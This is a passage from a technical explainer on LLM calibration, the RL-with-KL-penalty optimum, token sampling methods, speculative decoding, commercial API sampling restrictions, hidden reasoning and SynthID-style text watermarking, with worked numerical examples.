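*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports lower calibration errors for post-trained Qwen3 models than for their base versions, using three ways of measuring confidence. Since the other study found the opposite in the same model family, the result probably depends on the questions and on how researchers measure confidence.

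More tightly controlled experiments suggest that calibration depends on the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and gave it three kinds of further training on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, while DPO and more reinforcement learning did not.

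Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked another Qwen3 model as it trained on automatically checked mathematics problems. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even as its accuracy improved.

Much of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered, because post-training seems to exaggerate differences in confidence more than it erases them. Kadavath and colleagues divided the logits of an RLHF model by 2.5, which largely fixed its calibration on three tests. In a two-way choice, this would turn a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7% by using a small base model as a reference.

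Scoring practices add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

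Wagner and Abend argue that calling these models overconfident is a category error, because a system trained to give its best answer should put nearly all its probability on that answer. They are right about the training goal, but the measurements still matter to anyone who reads the probabilities as confidence. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out a probability instead, though they admit that current models may do this badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models, in the chat format, for a percentage for each option separately, and the calibration error averaged 0.61.

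### Reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on reward alone has no reason to preserve the variety of the base model's answers. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimum gives it a probability of 1. If several tie, any mixture of them is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. For simplicity, call that starting model the base model. The objective is then

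J(p) = sum_x p(x) r(x) - b D(p, p0)

Here x is a complete answer to a given prompt, p0(x) is its probability under the base model, p(x) is its probability under the new model, r(x) is its reward and b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, write r(x) as b ln exp(r(x)/b) and combine the two terms:

J(p) = -b sum_x p(x) ln( p(x) / (p0(x) exp(r(x)/b)) )

The products p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) do not add to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

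p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(p) = b ln Z - b D(p, p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. It gives each answer the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by b, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose two answers have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0 and 1, and b = 1. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, so Z is 1.687. Dividing each product by Z gives new probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. The objective is 0.52 with these probabilities, compared with 0.40 if the model is left unchanged and 0.08 if it always gives the second answer.

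| Penalty b | First answer, reward 0 | Second answer, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.424 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.831 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The formula applies to complete answers, but it also determines the next-token distribution. At the optimum, a first token gains probability if the base model's continuations from it tend to earn high rewards, even if few texts begin with it.

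### The Bayesian reading and its limit

The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a factor and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the resemblance is exact. The base model is the prior over answers. The evidence is an imagined observation that the answer is good, and the exponential of the reward is the probability of that observation given the answer.

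A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. In the example we can subtract 1 from both rewards without changing the posterior, because the constant cancels. The likelihoods are then exp(-1) = 0.368 and exp(0) = 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.221 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum gives 0.36 and 0.64 again. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights to bring its distribution close to this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

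For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the posterior gives every answer with a swear word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. Sampling from the base model and discarding every answer with a swear word would give the same distribution without any training. Korbak and colleagues see it as an advantage that their view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Their view also explains why the penalty preserves variety.

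The mathematics is sound, but developers choose the likelihood by choosing the reward and the value of b. No one observes that an answer is "good" the way they observe a coin landing heads. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and say that it gives little guidance on settings such as b.

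More importantly for the claim that GPT is Bayesian, the argument describes the target of training, not what happens when a model reads a prompt. The weights are fixed by then, and the network computes its output without using a reward. In the coin example, the prior was over the coin's bias and the evidence was the tosses in the prompt, whereas here the prior is over answers and the evidence is their reward.

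The two kinds of inference can conflict. Suppose that after heads, heads, tails, a base model gives the correct Bayesian forecast for the two-bias coin, 0.68 for heads. Developers then train it with a reward of 1 for each correct guess and b = 0.1. The average reward is 0.68 for "heads" and 0.32 for "tails", so the optimum multiplies the odds of heads by exp(3.6), or about 37. The trained model would output "heads" with a probability of 0.99. This output distribution is the exact posterior in Korbak and colleagues' sense, but it is badly overconfident as a forecast of the coin.

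## How is one token chosen from the distribution?

At each step, the sampler takes the logits and returns the number of one token. A typical sampler works as follows:

1. Take the logits from the network.
2. Lower the logits of any tokens that carry a penalty, and set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
3. Divide every logit by the temperature.
4. Discard the least probable tokens (truncation).
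5. Apply softmax to the remaining logits, so that the probabilities add to one again.
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and pick the token whose share of that range contains it.

Steps 2 to 4 are optional, and programs apply them in different orders. Sampling without them, directly from the next-token distribution, is called pure sampling. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) points out that every combination of settings amounts to plain sampling from an adjusted distribution.

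The settings described below take effect after the network outputs its logits. In the five-token example, the logits are the same under every setting, and so are the probabilities before adjustment: 0.472, 0.287, 0.174, 0.064 and 0.003. A setting can affect the network's later outputs only through the token picked, which becomes part of the next prompt.

### Temperature and greedy choice

With a temperature of T, the probability of token i becomes

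p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is raised to the same power, so the order of the tokens never changes. "Grey" is 148 times as probable as "sugary" at temperature 1, 12 times at temperature 2 and about 22,000 times at temperature 0.5.

As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy choice, and it needs no random number. Dividing by a temperature of 0 is undefined, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to choose greedily. As the temperature becomes very high, the distribution flattens, and each token's probability in the example approaches 0.2.

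### Top-k, top-p and min-p

The three best-known truncation rules differ in where they cut the list of tokens, sorted from most to least probable:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

With a top-p of 0.9, "grey" and "wet" together reach only 0.759, so the sampler also keeps "windy", which brings the total to 0.933. It then divides the three probabilities by that total to get the new ones. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.047, so the sampler keeps "sunny" too.

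| Token | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k of 2 | Top-p of 0.9 | Min-p of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0.657 | 0.353 | 0.622 | 0.506 | 0.474 |
| wet | 0 | 0.242 | 0.275 | 0.378 | 0.307 | 0.287 |
| windy | 0 | 0.089 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.174 |
| sunny | 0 | 0.012 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| sugary | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the random number is 0.64. At temperature 0.5, the sampler picks "grey", which covers the range from 0 to 0.657. With a top-p of 0.9, it picks "wet", which covers the range from 0.506 to 0.814. At temperature 2, it picks "windy".

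When a sampler combines temperature with truncation, the order can affect which tokens it keeps. At temperature 2, the top three tokens add up to only 0.842, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps a fourth, "sunny", if it is applied after the temperature, but only three tokens if it is applied before. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature does not change their order. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a sampler that applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and gives the recommended settings for Qwen3's reasoning mode as temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. By default, llama.cpp truncates before applying temperature.

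About a dozen truncation rules are in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, show that nearly all of them keep the most probable tokens and differ only in how many they keep. One exception is locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose surprisal is close to the distribution's average and can therefore exclude the most probable token.

### Penalties and masks

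A penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. One common kind subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each earlier occurrence. If "grey" has appeared twice and the penalty is 0.5, its logit falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and its probability falls from 0.472 to 0.248. "Wet" becomes the most probable token, with a probability of 0.409.

Masking can make the output follow a format. If a program accepts only "wet" or "sunny" as an answer, the sampler sets the other three logits to minus infinity, and softmax gives "wet" 0.818 and "sunny" 0.182. For a format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, the software works out after each token which tokens the format allows next and masks the rest. The output then has the right form, but the values in it can still be wrong.

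### Repetition and the unreliable tail

The classic evidence for changing a network's probabilities, even when they are good, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), in which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p sampling. They used GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million weights, to generate 5,000 continuations of web page openings with each method of choosing tokens. Each continuation was up to 200 tokens long. They counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, and measured how much probability GPT-2 itself assigned to the text.

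| Method | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy choice | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k of 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Greedy choice got stuck in loops, and so did beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. In GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so methods that favor the most probable text kept repeating it. Human writing is much less predictable than the text these methods produce. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, better models would not make the most probable text more like human writing.

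Pure sampling rarely looped, but it drifted into nonsense, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. The researchers blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability. If each step has a 2% chance of picking an unsuitable token, as in the earlier example, a 200-token text has a 98% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it.

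A fixed k is a poor remedy because sometimes hundreds of words could reasonably come next and sometimes only one. Top-p adjusts the number of candidate words accordingly. It also came closest to human text on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, scoring 0.97 out of 1, though top-k with k = 640 was close behind at 0.94.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works. If a network never overstates a probability by more than, say, 0.001, then any token it gives more than 0.001 must have some chance of coming next in real text. A threshold can therefore exclude every impossible token, but it also excludes possible tokens that are rare. The paper uses the softmax bottleneck to identify some of these rare tokens.

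The figures in the table are for a 2019 base model writing freely, and today's assistants seldom loop in ordinary use. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that low temperatures still raise the risk of loops in models that reason at length, and that developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p mainly for high temperatures. In one example, a sentence defines a rainbow and stops after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where top-p still keeps "water" and "a" as candidates. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at a tenth of the top probability, or 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with 80.9% and 19.1% after renormalization.

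On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Mistral model at temperature 1.5 got 18.4% right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it got 35.2% right with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. The lower temperature was therefore better for a user who only wanted correct answers, and the choice of rule then made little difference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The original analysis of human ratings had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which were a third of the total. With these included, and after a correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in one of 12 comparisons. They also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, using about 6,000 GPU-hours. They compared each sampler's best score over equal numbers of settings, since trying more settings raises the best score by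 luck alone. Min-p was no better than the other samplers overall, although it scored higher for two of 12 models with one version of the prompt. The later version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper still reports that raters preferred min-p.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) largely reconciles the two sides. La Rosa tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower at 1.3 than at 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, mostly because they ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer. He also ran four of these six with truncation. Every truncation rule improved accuracy at 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six models that tolerated high temperatures well, no rule reliably helped at 0.7 or 1.0, but each test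 had only 50 questions, so gains of up to nine points remain possible in those comparisons. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion weights, and the tests didn't cover creative writing, the original purpose of these rules.

Samplers can produce different texts and still reach similar accuracy. In the five-token example, top-p and min-p can share the same random draws and disagree only when the draw is "sunny", which has a probability of 0.064. Small differences like this accumulate. With a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, Khanbayov and Kurban found that 73% of paired min-p and top-p texts had diverged after 256 tokens, and 93.5% after 1,024. Yet accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points within each of the eight sampler pairs they measured.

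### One token at a time or whole sequences

Sampling each token from the model's unmodified distribution produces each complete text with exactly the probability that the chain rule assigns to it. This no longer holds in general once a sampler adjusts the distribution at individual steps.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, so the complete sequences have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A, although the most probable sequence starts with B.

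Temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities of A and B, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. The alternative is to square the probabilities of the complete sequences, which gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, and rescale those.

| Sequence | Original | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole sequences squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
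| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| B, only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Lowering the temperature thus made the most probable sequence less probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent, and prove that they are not. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the exact difference. To sharpen whole sequences by a power a, the sampler must give each next token x the weight

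p(x)^a × sum_c p(c | x)^a

where c runs over all possible continuations. Ordinary temperature uses only the first factor, with a = 1/T. In the example the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 0.18 and 0.16, and B gets 0.47. The sum looks ahead: it favours tokens that lead to a few probable continuations over tokens that lead to many improbable ones.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes the ordinary method as myopic. Lowering the temperature can even make texts more varied. In an example from *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), the first choice is between two options with probabilities of 51% and 49%. The likelier option leads to another 51-to-49 choice, while the other leads to a near certainty. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the likelier option, which has more varied continuations, so going from 0.5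 to 0.1 raises the entropy, a measure of spread, from about 1.05 to 1.08.

A number such as 42 may consist of several tokens. To measure how often a model will produce it at a given temperature, researchers must apply the temperature at each token position rather than to the probability of the whole number, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) explains.

Masks also ignore how likely each token is to lead to a valid text. Suppose a required format rules out A's second continuation. A mask does nothing at the first token, because A can still lead to a valid text, so the sampler picks A 60% of the time and the mask then forces the first continuation. But if we generated complete texts and discarded the invalid ones, texts starting with A would make up only 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the rest, which is the correct probability of A given that the text is valid.

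### Sampling from sharpened sequences

Karan and Du wanted to know whether sharpening whole sequences could make a base model reason better without further training. Nobody can list all possible texts and rescale their probabilities, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. It picks a random position in the current text and rewrites everything from there on. If the rewrite comes from the unadjusted model, the algorithm accepts it with probability

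min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(a - 1))

In the example with a = 2, the algorithm always accepts a move from one of A's sequences to B's sequence, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. After enough moves, the three sequences appear in the proportions 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. For real texts, Karan and Du used a = 4 and proposed rewrites at a low temperature, with a matching correction. They built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted rewrites per block.

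The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature at each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole sequences | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

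The new sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. However, sampling at an ordinary low temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500, and the new method generated almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by developing many candidate texts in parallel.

Later results are mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The method scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for greedy choice, and 10.0% on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, compared with 11.1% for greedy choice. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

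Sharpening can also make a majority vote over several answers less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three solutions lead to the right answer, with probabilities of 0.1 each, and one leads to a particular wrong answer, with 0.2. The other 0.5 is spread evenly over 50 solutions that all give different answers. The right answer leads by 0.3 to 0.2. Squaring each solution's probability and rescaling raises the right answer to 0.40 but the wrong answer to 0.53. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many samples will usually pick the wrong answer.

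Developers can also train the sharpened distribution into the weights. Unlike a sampler setting, this changes the network's own next-token distribution. For a given base model, the target is a special case of the optimum for reward with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the answer's own probability and the penalty weight b is 1/(a - 1). In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a search over 16 candidates raised the untrained model's score by 12.4 points, and training raised it by 11.6 points with one generation per question.

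### Why speculative decoding leaves the distribution unchanged

A large model normally runs once for every token it generates. Speculative decoding saves time by using a small, fast draft model to propose several tokens. The large model then checks them in one run, since a transformer can compute predictions for every position of an existing text at once.

Let q be the draft model's distribution and p the large model's, both after temperature and truncation. The system accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p - q), the amount by which the draft model underweighted each token.

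| Token | Large model, p | Draft model, q | Proposed and accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "grey" too often, so the system accepts it only five times in seven. The system rejects 20% of all proposals, and the replacements exactly make up the shortfall in "wet" and "windy". In general, a token is proposed and accepted with probability min(p, q), and replacement adds max(0, p - q). The two always sum to p, however bad the draft model is. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) contains the same proof.

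A poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution. If the system accepts 80% of proposals, as in the table, and the draft model proposes five tokens at a time, each run of the large model yields 3.7 tokens on average. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-weight translation and summarisation model two to three times as fast. With greedy choice, the system accepts a proposal only if it is the large model's top token, as *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) notes.

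Some faster variants do not keep the guarantee. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses one that accepts proposals more readily, with probability min(1, p/((1 - e)q)) for some tolerance e. With e = 0.2, "grey" would come out 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

### Randomness does not make a predictor Bayesian

Whether a predictor is Bayesian depends on how its probabilities change with evidence, and the sampler acts only after the network has computed those probabilities. Varied answers therefore don't make a model Bayesian, and neither does a temperature setting that controls how "uncertain" it is.

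Suppose a network gives the exact Bayesian forecast for the two-bias coin, which is 0.68 for heads after heads, heads, tails. A greedy sampler would always write "heads", so the output would have no randomness, but the forecast would still be Bayesian. The table of word-pair counts writes a different sentence each time when used with a random sampler, even though its probabilities are plain frequencies with no prior.

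Temperature can turn a Bayesian forecast into one that no Bayesian with the same two coins could make. At temperature 0.5, the 0.68 becomes 0.82, which is above 0.8, the highest forecast possible with these coins. A researcher who estimated the model's forecast by counting answers sampled at this temperature would wrongly conclude that the network had failed the test. Counting gives a fair estimate only at temperature 1 with no truncation, penalty or mask. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem.

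## What do the commercial interfaces add, fix and hide?

Users of the strongest commercial models can rarely see the probabilities. They reach a model through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a prompt over the internet and get text back. The company runs both the network and the sampler, and decides which settings to accept and how much of the output to return. As of December 2026, users can't set the temperature or truncation rule for several leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

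### Which settings still work

Anthropic has restricted its sampler settings model by model. Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, according to a developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tells developers to remove these settings and guide the model through the prompt instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that all three settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit them for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, as on Fable 5.1.

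The AWS page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the few sampling values that the model accepts on Amazon's cloud service. A request may set temperature to 1.0 or top-p to 0.99, but not both, and it can't use top-k. In the five-token weather example, a top-p of 0.99 would remove only "sugary".

Some intermediaries ignore the settings instead of rejecting them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores them for Opus 4.7. A researcher who requests a temperature of 0 there gets text sampled at the default setting and no error message.

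OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none", meaning the model doesn't reason before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so these settings are never available on them.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit; some values return an error | Always on |
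| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Remove; can return an error | On by default |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unsupported while the model reasons | Can be turned off |

OpenAI uses the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as an example in its API reference but says only that support for settings can differ between models. Google took a milder approach with Gemini 3, released in November 2025. Its developer guide strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause loops or worse results on difficult problems.

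Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the chosen token and the most probable alternatives. In the weather example, an API that returned them would give -0.75 for "grey" and -1.25 for "wet", so a single request would show how much more probable "grey" was. Without them, a user has to estimate this by repeating the request many times and counting the answers. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

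Neither Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 gives a reason for the restrictions. One possible motive is secrecy, since Finlayson and colleagues showed that exact outputs can identify the network that produced them. Another is that developers tune and test a reasoning model at particular settings, and it may perform worse at others.

With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also ended support for prefilling, where a request supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Experimenters used this technique because they could write "The next toss will be" as the start of the answer and record how the model continued. Putting the same words in an ordinary prompt tests something slightly different, because the model first reasons about them and then starts its own reply.

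Users can still choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, and require an output format such as JSON. On Fable 5.2, they can also have another model answer any request that the safety filters decline. Experimenters who leave this option on should check which model replied.

### What users of open-weight models can see

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-20b can run every step on their own computer. At each position, they can read all 201,088 logits, apply softmax and choose any sampler. They can also replace the sampler with a program that tries both "heads" and "tails" and records the probability of each, instead of drawing one at random. The model reasons before answering, but its reasoning is ordinary text that the user can read, edit or replace.

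An open-weight model loses some of this openness when a company hosts it, because the host decides what the API returns. A researcher testing Bayesian prediction can use the weights to measure a forecast of 0.68 to many decimal places in one run, but estimating it from 1,000 independent answers through a text-only API would still leave a standard error of about 0.015.

### The probability of an answer after hidden reasoning

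Returning log-probabilities would not fully solve the problem for a reasoning model. Such a model writes a reasoning text r before its answer, and different runs produce different texts. The chance of a particular answer is therefore a sum over all of them:

P(answer) = sum_r P(r) P(answer given r)

Suppose a user asks whether 391 is prime. The correct answer is "no", because 391 = 17 × 23. Imagine that the model can produce only three reasoning texts:

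| Reasoning text | P(r) | P("no" given r) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the factors 17 and 23 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| Tries every prime up to 13, then stops | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Reaches no conclusion | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.659 |

When the model reaches its answer, it gives "no" a probability of 0.99, 0.05 or 0.50, depending on what it has just written. Overall it answers "no" 65.9% of the time, but no softmax output contains that figure. A user who saw only the 0.99 would think the model almost always answers "no", while another user who asked the same question might see 0.05.

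Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model. If the model could plausibly continue in two ways at just 100 points in a reasoning text, there would be about 10^30 possible texts. Researchers can instead sample complete answers and count, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with 50 answers per question.

The effort setting can change the total without changing the network's weights. If higher effort raised the probability of the first text to 0.8 and lowered the other two to 0.15 and 0.05, the probability of "no" would rise to 0.82, while the probabilities in the third column would stay the same.

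Commercial APIs also hide most of the reasoning. On Haiku 5.5, Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default and gives a summary to developers who ask for it. Developers see neither P(r) nor r, so they can't tell which row of such a table their answer came from.

The same difficulty affects forecasts of a coin flip. If a model's reasoning ends with "heads is more likely, so I will answer heads", the next softmax output would give "heads" a probability close to 1, whatever the model's forecast was before it started reasoning. That probability measures how reliably the model follows its own text.

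### A watermark in the sampler

Text watermarking shows that the sampler is separate from the network. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would leave a statistical pattern in their word choices, so that it could estimate whether Claude had helped write a text. It did so to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The technique needs no retraining, as Raschka points out, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models too, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024.

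Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark with a version of the weather prompt. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" are plausible, and an ordinary sampler picks one with a random number. With the watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key and the previous few words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves would look random to the players, but someone who knew where in pi the game had started could recognise the sequence.

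Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes the method. At each step, the software combines the last four tokens with the key to produce a number called a seed. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then draws two candidates from the model's distribution, after any temperature and truncation, and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.

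Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. Two draws are both "grey" with probability 0.36, both "overcast" with probability 0.16, and one of each with probability 0.48. If the key gives "grey" a score of 1 and "overcast" a score of 0, "grey" wins every mixed pair, so its probability rises to 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so its probability falls to 0.36.

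| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Probability of "grey" | Probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All four combinations of scores are equally likely over random keys, so the average is exactly the model's own distribution. This works for any number of tokens. If G is the total probability of the tokens that score 1, one round changes the probability of token x from p(x) to

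p(x) × (1 + score of x - G)

Over random keys, the score and G both average one half and cancel, which leaves p(x). This depends on having two candidates per match; with three, "grey" would average only 0.588. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate version non-distortionary, and offer versions with more candidates for users who want a stronger watermark and accept somewhat lower quality.

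To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text. Scores in unmarked text should average 0.5, while the chosen word in the example has an average score of 0.62. A text with 200 choices like this one would contain about 124 tokens that score 1, against 100 in unmarked text, a gap of more than three standard deviations. If "grey" had a probability of 0.99, the average would be only 0.505. Exact facts and most computer code therefore carry little of the watermark, as do short passages.

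A full tournament has many rounds, generally 30 in the experiments, each with new scores. Running it literally would take 2^30 (about a billion) draws per token, but the software can apply the formula above 30 times instead. On the open model Gemma 7B, watermarking this way increased the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds. Dathathri and colleagues also combine the watermark with speculative decoding.

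The company uses the same key for every request, so a particular user doesn't see the average over keys. If the same four tokens come before the gap, the scores are the same too. In the third row of the table, a user who asked for the word 1,000 times would see "grey" about 840 times, although the network's probability stayed at 0.6. Software can prevent this by recording which contexts it has already used and leaving the watermark out when they recur. In most of the experiments, however, it kept this record for only one response, which prevents loops within a text but reduces the variety between texts. Anthropic's explanation of the watermark doesn't give exact settings, so its readers can't correct for the effect when they count Claude's answers.

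### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

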